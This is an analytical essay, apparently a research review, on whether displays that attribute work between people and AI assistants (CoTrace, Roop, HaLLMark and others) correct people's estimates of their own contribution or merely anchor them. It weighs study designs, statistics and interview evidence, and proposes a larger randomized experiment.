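Ye's argument also explains why catching people who use AI isn't enough. In 2026, ICML used hidden prompts to find reviews that seemed to break the stricter of its two AI policies, and rejected hundreds of submissions. This method can show that a reviewer used a model, but not whether the reviewer understood the criticism. Reviewers take on a duty to understand it when they agree to review a paper, however little of the review they write. Similarly, Hong and colleagues say that a manager who approves an email drafted by a secretary is responsible for sending it.

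Ye accepts that a trace can still be useful evidence. If it shows that the reviewer passed on the AI's objection unchanged, the conference has a good reason to ask the reviewer to defend it. A trace could also protect people from unfair blame. Hong and colleagues cite research in which people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. A record of what the driver could control would be relevant there, although someone would still have to decide how much control is enough for blame.

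Ye proposes adding checkpoints at the most important judgments, such as a reviewer's final recommendation. At each one, a person would have to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. This tests understanding more directly than a log does, and it doesn't require a record of every prompt. But a reviewer could ask the AI to write the explanation too, so a written answer might not be enough.

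Recording contributions can also change how people work. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as lazy or careless. If people lose credit when their AI use is recorded, some will move it to private tools that the shared log doesn't cover. The log would then overstate their share, as it would if Dan pasted in a plan from another chatbot.

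### What a breakdown can correct

A breakdown can correct Tess if she wrongly believes the thesis was her idea, but it can't settle her disagreement with the teacher about standards of credit. To settle that, they need to discuss the assignment's rules or the reasons for preferring one standard to another.

A breakdown might still change her standard for giving credit without telling her any new facts. It usually lists the AI beside the user as a second contributor, which is closer to the story about an AI artist than to the one about a tool. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that this presentation alone could lead her to give the AI more credit. To test this, researchers would need to ask her who proposed the thesis and how much credit each party deserves, before and after she sees the breakdown. If she says both times that the AI proposed the thesis but gives it more credit afterwards,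 the breakdown has not corrected a mistake about who proposed it.

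## Does seeing an analysis of the conversation change people's estimates?

Kim and colleagues tested this with ten students who had each planned a trip with a chatbot. The students rated their own and the AI's contributions before and after inspecting CoTrace's analysis of their own conversation. In the abstract of their May 2026 paper, they write that the analysis shifted perceived contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale, "revealing systematic miscalibration". Some ratings did change a lot, but it is much less clear that they became more accurate.

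### Planning a day for visiting parents

Kim and colleagues recruited undergraduate and graduate students through Slack, a messaging service, and paid them $20 an hour. The students worked in five pairs. Each student planned one trip with a chatbot and another, to a different destination, with their partner on Slack. Three pairs did the chatbot task first and two did the partner task first, which roughly balanced the effects of practice and tiredness.

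In the chatbot session, students imagined their parents were coming for a short visit and planned one day for them, from morning to evening, with meals, sights and breaks. The instructions placed the hotel in Manhattan and listed the parents' preferences, such as a relaxed pace, little walking, famous landmarks and good food. Students had to talk naturally with the chatbot for at least four turns instead of pasting in the instructions.

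After both sessions, each student opened their chatbot conversation in a web viewer. The viewer showed the goals CoTrace had found and the requirements under each goal, with percentages for how much the student and the AI had shaped and executed them. It also marked indirect influences and linked the scores to the actions behind them. The students then filled in a survey and gave a short interview, and one researcher sorted their answers into themes.

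### How the ratings changed

The students gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for their own goal shaping, the AI's goal shaping, their own execution and the AI's execution. They also rated their satisfaction with the AI.

Kim and colleagues report two averages for each rating. The signed average counts a rise as positive and a fall as negative, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The absolute average ignores direction and measures only how far people moved. Together, they reveal how many points the ten students added and subtracted in total:

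points up = 10 × (absolute average + signed average) / 2

points down = 10 × (absolute average − signed average) / 2

| Rating | Signed average | Absolute average | Points up | Points down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 18 |
| AI's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Own goal shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 | 6 | 4 |
| AI's goal shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Satisfaction with the AI | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |

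The "nearly 2 points" in the abstract is the change in own execution, the largest of the four changes in perceived contribution. The four absolute changes average about 1.2 points.

The students' rating of their own execution is also the only one that moved far in one direction. None of them raised it, and together they lowered it by 18 points. The AI's execution rating rose by only 5 points in total, and nobody lowered it. If the students gave whole-number ratings, at least half of them left it unchanged.

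Students took 18 points from themselves and gave only 5 to the AI. The two changes could differ because the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. A student who gave both parties a 5 at the start would have had no room to raise the AI's rating. Students may also have first answered the easier question of whether they did a lot, as people in Schroeder's studies of human groups seem to have done. If so, the percentages in the viewer would have made them think about shares for the first time.

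Some students raised the AI's rating for goal shaping, by 6 points in total, and others lowered it, by 10, so the signed average is small because these changes mostly cancel out. The absolute average of 1.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because an absolute average can't be negative and even meaningless changes make it larger. If ten people chose both of their ratings at random from 1 to 5, the expected absolute change would also be exactly 1.6. The students were surely not answering at random, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much their answers would have varied if they had just answered the same question twice.

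### Could the changes be due to chance?

Kim and colleagues write that the analysis "significantly shifts perceived contributions", but they give no p-value or confidence interval with these averages. They do report significance tests for their simulations.

The published averages allow a rough check of whether chance could explain this fall. Suppose each rating that changed was as likely to go up as down. The probability that k changed ratings all go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)^k. A student can lower a rating by at most 4 points, so at least five students must have lowered their own execution rating for the total fall to reach 18 points. If only five did, the probability is about 6 per cent. If all ten did, it is 0.2 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, though the averages alone don't show that it is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

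By the same test, the change in the rating of the AI's execution could be due to chance. At most five students can have raised that rating, so the probability of getting such a result by chance is at least 6 per cent.

On average, students' ratings of goal shaping changed by −0.4 for the AI and +0.2 for themselves. If they gave whole-number ratings, the standard errors, which measure how much an average would typically vary between groups of this size, must be at least 0.54 and 0.33 respectively. Both are larger than the changes, so the study gives no good reason to think that students in general would move either rating up or down.

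### What the students noticed

Nine of the ten students said the tool had helped them notice something about the collaboration they had missed. Several mentioned decisions the AI had made. One student, P1, was surprised by "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". P6 agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions", which became the paper's title. P2 wanted to write more specific prompts as a result.

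These comments fit the idea that people overlook choices inside a finished draft. They are also better evidence than the ratings of what the students learned, because a student who mentions hidden decisions has probably looked at more than a percentage. But the students were talking to the researchers who had built the tool, and may have praised it more than they otherwise would have. They could also say that the tool revealed something new without having learned much from it, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether they could now correctly identify who had made a particular decision.

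The comments also seem to conflict with the ratings. Students who discovered that the AI had made more decisions than they thought would presumably raise its rating for goal shaping, but on average students lowered it. The surprised students may have raised it while others lowered it by more. Some students may have been surprised by a few details but still seen a lower overall percentage for the AI than they expected. Or students may have thought of small decisions about the itinerary as part of carrying out the plan. The published results don't connect each student's comments to that student's ratings, so they can't show which of these happened.

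Some students objected to the analysis. It credited the AI with indirect influence for offering options such as a summit or a rooftop view. P6 accepted that the AI had offered them but thought they were too minor to count. Rereading the conversation wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much weight the options deserve. P7 wondered what the difference was between shaping a goal 50 per cent and 55 per cent, and suggested that the viewer show how it calculated the figures. That request is reasonable, given how much such figures depend on the choice of judge and scoring rule.

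### Were the new ratings more accurate?

The published averages only compare the students' later ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, with their earlier ones, so they don't show whether the ratings moved closer to a measured share of the work.

For execution, students' ratings of their own contribution probably did move toward CoTrace's figures. Models did nearly all the execution in the 638 public conversations, and CoTrace gave at least one student in this study no credit for execution. If the other students saw similar figures, lowering their ratings brought them closer to those figures.

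The results for goal shaping are harder to interpret as a correction. On the web page for *Measuring, Inducing, and Exposing Goal-Level AI Contributions in Collaboration*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues warn that without such an analysis users "may underestimate how much AI shaped their work". If that had been the students' main mistake, and the analysis had corrected it, they should have rated the AI higher for goal shaping after seeing the analysis.

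However, the average change could be small because students corrected their ratings in opposite directions. CoTrace assigned the students between 36.2 and 92.0 per cent of the goal shaping in their chatbot conversations, which leaves between 8.0 and 63.8 per cent for the AI. Suppose two students each give the AI a 3, and the analysis then assigns the AI 8 per cent in the first student's conversation and 64 per cent in the second's. If the first student lowers the rating to 2 and the second raises it to 4, both have moved in the right direction by CoTrace's measure, but the average change is zero. Comparing each student's change with the figures in their own analysis would test correction better than the averages do, although ten students would allow only a rough test.

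CoTrace's figures for goal shaping may also be less accurate than usual in this study. The relaxed pace and the short walks came from the researchers' instructions, but a student who passed them on to the chatbot would get the credit for them, just as Dan would for a plan he had pasted in from another chatbot. A student who remembers that the instructions supplied most of the conditions might sensibly give themselves a 3 for goal shaping. If they then see a high percentage in the viewer and change their rating to a 4, the new rating is closer to CoTrace's measure but further from an accurate account of where the conditions came from.

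### Following the number on the screen

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even when it is barely informative. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the scores in the viewer could have anchored the students' later ratings. A student who has just read that the AI did almost all the execution will find it awkward to give their own execution a 5, even if they have read none of the messages behind the score.

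When the tool's score is accurate, people's ratings move toward it whether they anchor on the score or come to understand the conversation better. Researchers therefore can't tell which happened in a study where everyone sees the tool's real output.

People can also believe an analysis of themselves that is generated at random. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. The researchers told them that a gauge on the screen showed an algorithm's judgment of how positive or negative their writing was, but the gauge moved at random as they wrote. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

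Some participants had even tested the gauge by typing cheerful words to see how it reacted. Others made excuses for its mistakes, and one wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". This was a small pilot without a comparison group, and four of the 12 people had used early versions that the researchers were still fixing. But the pilot raises doubts about treating people's agreement with an algorithm as evidence that the algorithm is right, even about their own mood.

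The students who used CoTrace also agreed with its analyses, and they had better reasons to agree than the people watching the gauge, because they could check the analyses against their own messages. But they couldn't use those messages to check whether the AI did 38 per cent of the goal shaping rather than 55 per cent, so they mostly had to trust the tool on the percentages.

### What counts as execution?

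The students may also have changed their ratings because their idea of execution changed. The survey gave "determining where to go" as an example of execution, whereas CoTrace counts producing the output as execution, such as searching for sights or drafting the itinerary.

A student might ask the chatbot for sights, pick six, and let it write the itinerary. By the survey's example, the student did much of the execution and could reasonably answer 4. If the student then learned from using the viewer that "execution" there means producing the plan, they might answer 1. The rating would fall by 3 points, although the student's beliefs about who picked the sights and who wrote the itinerary had not changed. Six such students would account for all 18 points.

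Something like this seems to have happened with P8, the student who got no credit for execution and objected that the analysis missed the work of choosing. P8 also conceded that "in hindsight from an execution point I did nothing", and so seems to have accepted the tool's definition of execution while still believing that choosing was a real contribution.

CoTrace may not count choosing as goal shaping either. Its instructions tell the model not to treat a "one-off decision" as a requirement. If a student picks one museum over another without stating a condition that the plan must meet, the tool may give the student no credit for that choice in either role. Such choices are a large part of what people do in trip planning.

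Researchers who study illness call this kind of change a response shift. Patients' ratings of their own quality of life can change because they have started to judge it differently, rather than because their health has changed. According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a person may use a different internal standard for the same scale, give different weights to the parts of what they are rating, or redefine what they are rating. A student who changes what they mean by "execution" is redefining what they are rating.

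The term "response shift" comes from research in education. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of an intervention to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, people rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, but said in interviews that the intervention had helped them. Howard and colleagues suggested that people had learned to judge their own dogmatism more strictly. Their remedy was a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the intervention. Comparing this rating with the one they give their present selves should show how much they have changed, because they use the same standard for both.

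A then-test wouldn't solve the problem in the CoTrace study, because the students' conversations were already over and both of their ratings concerned the same past events. The students had also received new information about those events, so a difference between their ratings isn't necessarily a response shift, even though it would meet Howard's definition. The then-test has critics even when it is used with patients. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, for example, argues that the method introduces biases of its own.

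A simpler remedy is to define execution the same way, with the same examples, both times. Researchers could also ask about choosing and writing separately. If students still lowered their rating for writing the itinerary, they would probably be correcting a mistake about what had happened.

### Would a human partner have the same effect?

The students used the viewer only for their conversations with the chatbot. They might have lowered their estimates of their own share of the execution just as much after seeing an analysis of the trip they planned with another student. People in human teams claim less of the work when they consider what each partner did, even without new information, so an analysis of any collaboration could have this effect.

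Kim and colleagues also ran CoTrace on the human conversations, so they had the data for the comparison. One person's share of the goal shaping in these conversations ranged from 7.4 to 100 per cent, a much wider range than with the chatbot. Indirect influence made up 14.8 per cent of the influential messages, compared with 25.3 per cent with the chatbot. If hidden influence is what surprises people, an analysis of the human conversations should change their estimates less.

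There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Students described the human conversations as more of a back-and-forth, and in some pairs one person did nearly all the goal shaping. A student who hadn't realized that their partner did most of the planning would have to correct their estimates a lot. Showing students analyses of both their human and AI conversations would have revealed whether the large fall in their estimates of their own share of the execution was specific to AI.

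### Separating correction from anchoring

A larger experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would plan a trip with a chatbot and then estimate what percentage of the goal shaping the AI had done. The researchers would define goal shaping with examples and use the same definition throughout. They would also ask participants factual questions about the conversation, such as who first suggested a rest after lunch. People who hadn't seen CoTrace's output would prepare the correct answers from the log, because otherwise the test would only measure agreement with CoTrace.

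The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- people who reread the raw conversation for as long as the others use the viewer
- people who see the accurate analysis
- people who see the analysis with the AI's overall percentage raised by 20 points
- people who see the analysis with the AI's overall percentage lowered by 20 points

Everyone would then answer the same questions again. Changes in the answers of the group with the raw conversation would measure the effect of refreshing people's memory or asking them twice. The students in the CoTrace study might well have needed their memory refreshed, since six of the ten had planned another trip between talking to the chatbot and using the viewer. But rereading alone may not correct people's estimates. In the riddle experiment by Lepper and colleagues, people who had the transcript in front of them still claimed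 far more credit than outside raters gave them.

The two groups with altered percentages would measure anchoring. Suppose CoTrace assigns the AI 40 per cent of the goal shaping, so one group sees 60 per cent and the other sees 20. The requirements and messages under these figures are accurate for both. If people rely on the messages, both groups should give about the same estimate. If they copy the percentage, their estimates should be 40 points apart. The pull of the displayed number is:

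pull = (average estimate after seeing 60 − average estimate after seeing 20) / (60 − 20)

If the groups average 50 and 34 per cent, the pull is 16/40, or 0.4. Each extra point shown on the screen then raises the estimate by 0.4 points, even though the conversation is the same. Following the number can be reasonable, because people have some reason to trust a tool that researchers give them. But a strong pull would mean that a changed estimate is poor evidence that someone understands the conversation better.

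People seem unlikely to notice if a percentage is changed by 20 points, because CoTrace weights influences by strength and its percentages needn't match a simple count of requirements. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* describes a randomized trial in which an app on people's watches raised or lowered their step counts by 40 per cent. Interviews after the study confirmed that they had believed the altered figures. Researchers who altered CoTrace's percentages would have to tell people the truth at the end, as in any study that deceives people.

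The factual questions would measure more directly whether the analysis corrects people's mistakes. If people who see the accurate analysis answer more of these questions correctly than people who reread the conversation, the analysis has improved their knowledge of what happened. If only their percentage estimates change, they have probably followed the tool's number or adopted its way of weighing contributions.

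A week later, everyone would answer again without seeing the conversation or the analysis. If people's estimates returned to their original values, that would suggest the displayed number had only a passing effect, though people also forget facts in a week. The most convincing result would be that people who had seen the accurate analysis still gave better estimates and remembered who had suggested what.

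This would take many more than ten people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group, or about 256 across four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Adding groups that plan with a human partner would test whether the effect is specific to AI.

### Two graders and the same logs

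Kim and colleagues also tried the tool with two people judging someone else's work. They asked these evaluators to imagine that they were teaching assistants for a machine-learning course. Two students had each used an AI on the same assignment and scored 100. The evaluators read the students' conversations with the AI, rated from 1 to 5 how much each student had relied on it, and decided whether to change the scores. They then inspected the same conversations with CoTrace and answered again.

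| Evaluator | Student | Reliance before | Reliance after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The evaluators changed three of the four reliance ratings, each by one point, and none of the scores. Evaluator 2 lowered both ratings after concluding that the students had done more of the goal shaping than was apparent from the raw logs. The tool didn't clearly bring the evaluators closer together. They ended up agreeing about student B, but the gap between their ratings of student A grew from one point to two.

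Both evaluators said the tool made the conversations quicker and easier to assess. Evaluator 1 pointed out that someone with a long log may read only the beginning. The tool could therefore help a teacher who has fifty logs to read, even if it doesn't change any grades. But the evaluators were seeing each conversation for the second time, so some of what they noticed might have come from rereading.

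The two evaluators' scores for student A differed by 100 points both before and after they saw the breakdown. Evaluator 1 gave the student zero because the AI had completed the assignment, while evaluator 2 saw no reason to deduct points. Evaluator 2 had also rated student A's reliance on the AI fairly high at first, so the two seem to have disagreed mainly about what the assignment allowed, which a breakdown can't settle.

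## Do other records of the process change estimates?

A record of who did what can omit percentages like those that may have anchored the students who used CoTrace. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) tested Roop, an image editor that shows people a coloured map of their edits after they finish.

They recruited 20 people at a large software company. Ten had edited images for less than two years, and seven for at least five. Each person edited two pictures, spending about 15 minutes on each after choosing a mood for it from a list. For one picture, they selected an area and typed what they wanted, and an AI generated it. For the other, the AI first proposed edits to parts of the picture, such as the sky or a road. People could preview these proposals, accept or reject them, and ask for changes in a chat. They could also ignore the proposals, paint over an area with a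 brush and type their own request.

After each picture, people rated who had made the creative decisions, from 1 (all the AI's) to 7 (all their own). Fourteen of the 20 gave themselves a lower rating when the AI had proposed edits, four a higher one, and two the same one. The median fell from 5 to 4 (p = 0.046).

Everyone gave these ratings before seeing the map, so the map didn't cause the fall. The AI generated the changes in both tasks, so the ratings presumably differed because of who decided what to change, which suggests that people count those decisions as part of their contribution. One participant said of working with the AI's proposals, "my job is to approve or disapprove". The lower ratings may well be correct, since the AI did make more of the decisions. But the pictures, moods and results also differed between the tasks, and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold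 of 0.05.

### How the map gets its colours

People then looked again at the picture for which the AI had proposed edits. They circled areas in red where the creative decisions were mostly theirs, in blue where the decisions were mostly the AI's, and in purple where the decisions were shared. They explained these choices before seeing Roop's map of the same picture. They could point at a region to read the AI's proposals for it and their own replies.

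The colours on the map depend on how many actions Roop recorded in each region:

c = T + V + M + R + A

T is the number of chat messages the person sent about the region, V is the number of proposals they previewed, and M is the number of times they asked for more proposals like one they had seen. R is 1 if they rejected a proposal and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if they applied one. Roop then ranks the regions from the lowest score to the highest and turns each rank into a colour between blue (0) and red (1):

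t = rank / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of regions, and ranks start at 0. If the sky scores 2, the buildings 3 and the road 10, their ranks are 0, 1 and 2, and their t values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The buildings get a colour halfway along the scale, although the person did only slightly more to them than to the sky.

The one exception is that any area the person painted with the brush automatically gets the maximum, because the person chose the area and wrote the instruction.

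Sahni and colleagues call the result "negotiation intensity" and say that it doesn't measure creative contribution. But they described the map's colours to participants in terms of human and AI creative effort, and asked whether the map matched where participants remembered spending their "creative energy". Participants therefore had good reason to think that red marked regions that were mostly their own work.

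### Remembering more without claiming more

After looking at the history, six of the 20 people reconsidered either input they had forgotten or where an idea had come from. One participant, P2, had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's. After seeing the history, P2 remembered giving opinions on how the buildings should look and said they would now make that area "more purple". P6 had left out an edit near a car and said, "I would have circled it if I remembered."

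P10 also remembered a request they had forgotten, but still considered the road in their picture mainly the AI's. They had tried repeatedly to get the road they wanted, become frustrated and accepted what the AI produced. "You win," they said of the AI. Because the road wasn't what they wanted, remembering one more request gave P10 little reason to claim more of it.

Researchers would need to ask about memory and credit separately, before and after people see the record. The history corrected both P2's and P10's memory, but only P2 changed their mind about who deserved the credit. Researchers who asked only about credit would conclude that the history had no effect on P10, and they couldn't tell the two participants apart if they asked only about memory. Someone else might change their mind about credit because a region is bright red, without remembering anything new.

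Sahni and colleagues asked people whether they would change their annotations but didn't test their memory of the session before and after. The interviews still give some evidence about forgetting, because P2 and P6 forgot their own input within a session of 60 to 75 minutes. Some participants had edited a second picture in the meantime, which may have made forgetting more likely. This was much sooner than in *The AI Memory Gap*, where people forgot the sources of ideas over about a week, so a history could be useful even on the day someone does the work.

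The study can't show how much of the change came from the map and its history, because nobody reviewed their picture a second time without them. Circling areas and explaining the choices aloud could have brought back memories too. Some interview questions also encouraged people to reconsider. For one question, the interviewer was to tell participants that their decisions in one region had shaped the AI's proposals for another, then ask whether knowing this changed how they thought about their contribution. A person might claim more credit after hearing that, even if they had never seen a map.

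There is also no independent measure of anyone's contribution to compare with the annotations. P2's new annotation fits the facts better in one respect, because the log contains the opinions P2 had forgotten. Whether the buildings are a shared work or still mostly the AI's depends on how much weight those opinions deserve.

### Effort and credit

Roop's score weights every recorded action equally, but people judged an action by what it achieved. P16 repeatedly redirected unsuitable proposals for a street and felt that they were "doing the heavy lifting". P10 put similar effort into the road but credited the AI with the result. Regions like these could have the same score, even though P16 thought their effort had directed the work and P10 thought theirs had failed to.

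The score can also be high for someone who has contributed little. Every preview adds a point, so a person can raise a region's score just by looking through the AI's alternatives. P19 spent time doing this for a building but still attributed it mainly to the AI, because the idea had not been P19's own. But a person who gives one clear instruction and likes the result gets a low score. P5 asked for snow, accepted it with little further discussion, and felt that the map understated this contribution.

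The rule for the brush caused a different problem. Eleven of the 20 people distinguished between asking for something and deciding what it would look like. P14 had wanted zombies but had no particular kind in mind, and thought the map gave them too much credit for the ones the AI had drawn. P13 had asked for cement and wreckage in the background, but the AI had decided what the cement looked like. P13 called the map "very spot on of what I touched" but also "too simple of a calculation", and kept their original annotation.

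Every brush edit gets the maximum, so the colour would have been the same if P13 had described each crack in the cement. Some of the disagreement is therefore about this rule, and a different one might have avoided it. The map would need to show the request for cement separately from the decision about its appearance, much as CoTrace separates goal shaping from execution. Dividing the picture into smaller regions wouldn't help, since both concern the same part of the picture.

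The interviewer's description of the map makes the disagreements harder to interpret. P13 might not have objected if the interviewer had said that red marked the areas where Roop had recorded the most activity. Sahni and colleagues didn't test that description, so their study can't show how people would respond to a history that didn't seem to be about credit.

### Splitting the credit for someone else's picture

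People may object to a breakdown even when none of the work is theirs. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, made videos of a system called ArtSplit, which tracks what an artist and an image generator do and divides ownership between them. In one example, the artist gets 45 per cent (30 for the prompt and 15 for refining the picture) and the AI gets 55 per cent (20 for brainstorming, 15 for the sketch and 20 for iteration).

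Jovanovska and colleagues designed ArtSplit to provoke discussion. According to Sahni and colleagues, the artists who responded to it disputed that measurable activity could directly represent creative intent, agency or ownership. They were judging another artist's process, so they had no memories of it for the display to correct. Like P13, they objected to what the recorded actions should count for. Their objection doesn't show whether such a display would make artists more accurate about their own work.

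Other designers have tried to show effort without a percentage. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) describes DraftMarks, a tool that uses images such as eraser crumbs to mark passages the writer revised. The marks could remind a writer of work that isn't visible in the finished text. But they have the same limitation as Roop's colours, because heavy revision may mean either that the writer shaped a passage or that they never got it right.

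The paper argues for displays that emphasise the writer's creativity, to counter readers' prejudice against work made with AI. Such a display might also raise the writer's opinion of their own contribution. But that opinion wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because the designers would have chosen what to include in order to counter readers' prejudice.

### Watching the share while writing

People who see a record while they work can change the work in response. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) asked 13 creative writers to spend 20 minutes on each of two short stories, with optional help from GPT-4. For one story, the writers used a plain text editor with a list of their prompts and the AI's replies beside it. For the other, they used HaLLMark, which highlights text copied from the AI and shows a timeline of the prompts and a pie chart of the writer's and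 the AI's shares of the text.

The AI's text made up 13.66 per cent of the average story in the plain editor and 3.48 per cent in HaLLMark. But the writers asked for help about equally often, making an average of 5.66 requests for new text in the plain editor and 6.29 in HaLLMark.

When they could see the percentage, the writers may have ignored more of the AI's replies, or they may have reworded more of them. One said that the highlighting and the chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". HaLLMark counts a passage as the writer's once they have rewritten it. The fall from 13.66 to 3.48 per cent therefore shows that the writers kept less of the AI's wording, but the AI may have supplied just as many ideas.

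HaLLMark lets writers mark passages by hand as influenced by the AI, and they marked about 3 per cent of their text this way. Hoque and colleagues had tried to detect such influence automatically but judged the methods too unreliable. The display therefore shows an influence on the ideas only if the writer noticed it and chose to mark it, so it can't correct a writer who overlooked one.

Hoque and colleagues also asked how comfortable the writers would be publishing each story under their own name. The average rating was 3.39 out of 7 for the plain editor and 4.92 for HaLLMark, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 2.00–4.76 and 4.15–5.69. They call this rating "ownership", but comfort with publishing is different from an estimate of one's share. Even if the rise is real, the writers may not have seen the same work differently, because their HaLLMark stories contained less of the AI's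 text. The writers had also read the United States Copyright Office's policy on AI before the session. Some of their comfort may have come from having a record they could show to a publisher.

The best evidence about estimates is a comment by one writer, who had felt at times that they were overusing the AI. HaLLMark then showed that 90 or 95 per cent of the writing was theirs, which was "more than I thought". Another said the display made them "less confused" about what they and the AI had each produced. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the writers could measure their contribution better with HaLLMark. But they didn't ask anyone to estimate their share of the writing in either editor, so they couldn't check whether HaLLMark made such estimates more accurate.

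A live percentage can also become a target. Hoque and colleagues cite guidance from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, that limits AI-generated text to 5 per cent but gives no method for measuring it. By HaLLMark's measure, the average story written with the display would meet this limit, but the average story written without it would not. A writer just above the limit could get below it by rewording a few sentences.

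### Four students and a set of bars

Welzel and Vincent also built a live display, after their experiment on how AI suggestions influence people's writing. Writers paste any AI output they consult into a panel beside their draft. Bars show how similar the draft is to that output and update as the writer types. Four undergraduates tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, using any AI they liked and thinking aloud.

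One student noticed a bar jump after pasting in some of the AI's text. Another tried to push the bars "lower, like down, down". A third student had expected the bar for structure to be higher and felt reassured that they had relied on the AI less than they thought. The remaining student concluded, "I'm using a bit of the suggestion... but I could rely more on it".

The last two reactions suggest that a display can lead people to lower their estimate of the AI's share. But a low bar on the display is weak evidence that the AI had little influence, since a text can follow an AI's outline closely and use hardly any of its wording.

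A low bar also doesn't show whether the AI's suggestions are good, so by itself it is a poor reason to use more of them. But the student who thought they could rely on the AI more said they always ran their finished papers through AI detectors, so they may have taken the low bars to mean that they could use more of the AI's text without the paper looking like a chatbot's.

Welzel and Vincent describe the bars as an aid to "calibration" because students used them to decide how much AI they wanted in their writing. This differs from learning to accept the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They make no strong claims from their study, which had four students and no version without the bars for comparison.

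### A report on years of conversations

The displays by Hoque and colleagues and by Welzel and Vincent each cover a single piece of writing. Cheng and colleagues gave each of the 52 people who analysed their chat histories a report on everything they had uploaded. Its five screens of charts, with examples from the person's own messages, showed which personal topics they had raised, how often they had asked the AI to tell them what to think or do, how often they had asked for help working something out, and how this had changed over time.

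The participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They generally agreed that the report was accurate (average 5.94), that they had learned something new (6.12) and that parts of it surprised them (5.33). They agreed less strongly that it had made them think more carefully about how they use AI (4.83). In their written comments, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote that they "kind of felt a little gross" when they saw how often they had asked the AI what to do.

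Many of these people had misjudged how they used AI before they saw the report, so they probably learned something from it. Their agreement with it is weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the labels behind the charts were partly a matter of opinion and few people could check a chart of thousands of messages from memory. They could check the example messages, but these covered only a few labels.

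A person can also misread an accurate figure. One participant knew they often asked the AI what to think or do, "but not 66% of the time!" The charts compared two ways of asking personal questions, so the 66 per cent was presumably a share of those questions and excluded requests for facts or code. In one public chat collection that Cheng and colleagues studied, 38 per cent of the messages were personal questions. For someone with the same mix, 66 per cent of the personal questions would be about 25 per cent of all messages. A user who remembers only "66 per cent" could end up with a less accurate idea of their overall use than they had before.

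Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people for one change they would make. The most common answer, given by 19, was to hand fewer judgments to AI. Sixteen of these planned to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their own instincts more, and three planned to prompt the AI differently. Seven people wanted to use AI more, six wanted to tell it less about their personal lives, and six didn't intend to change anything. In answer to a separate question about their current use, 25 thought it was about right, 23 thought it was more than they would like, and 4 thought it was less.

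These participants may have been unusually willing to reconsider their habits. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 met the requirements, and only 52 of those came back with their data and finished the study. People who go to that trouble to see a report on themselves are probably more curious about their AI use than most.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's behaviour changed later, and some of the intentions may not last. One participant knew they needed to use AI less but said using it was "kind of unavoidable" in their work situation. Preferences in the moment may also keep people from following through. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of answers to personal questions. People preferred the answers that gave a judgment directly, but chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

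Researchers could check whether people acted on their intentions by asking them to upload their histories again a few months later. They would need a comparison group that sees its report only at the end, because the proportion of messages asking the AI for a judgment had already been rising for years. Before the second upload, both groups could also rank the ways they had used AI since the first. If the people who had seen a report ranked these new uses more accurately than the comparison group, they would have become better at noticing what they do, rather than just remembering a chart.

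### Which way do the estimates move?

The displays led people to different conclusions about their own part. The table includes the CoTrace study for comparison.

| Study | What people saw | When | People | What some of them concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Shares of goal shaping and execution | After a conversation | 10 | They had done less of the execution |
| Sahni and colleagues | Their own actions in each part of a picture | After editing | 20 | They had given input they later forgot |
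| Hoque and colleagues | Share of text copied from the AI | While writing | 13 | They had written more than they thought |
| Welzel and Vincent | Similarity to the AI's text | While writing | 4 | They had relied on the AI less than they thought |
| Cheng and colleagues | How often they asked the AI for a judgment | After months or years of use | 52 | They had handed over more judgments than they realized |

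Whether people raise or lower their estimates of their own share seems to depend on what the display counts. People who saw their own actions or the wording of their text sometimes concluded that they had done more than they had thought. When the display counted execution or requests for a judgment, people tended to conclude that they had done less. In the studies by Hoque and colleagues and by Welzel and Vincent, the evidence is comments by one or two people, so the pattern is tentative.

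The people's first estimates might also have been wrong in different ways. A novelist who worries about using AI at all may overestimate its share of the work, while a student planning a trip may not have thought about its share. The display could then have made both estimates more accurate. But the same pattern would appear if everyone had started with a reasonable estimate and adopted whatever standard the display used.

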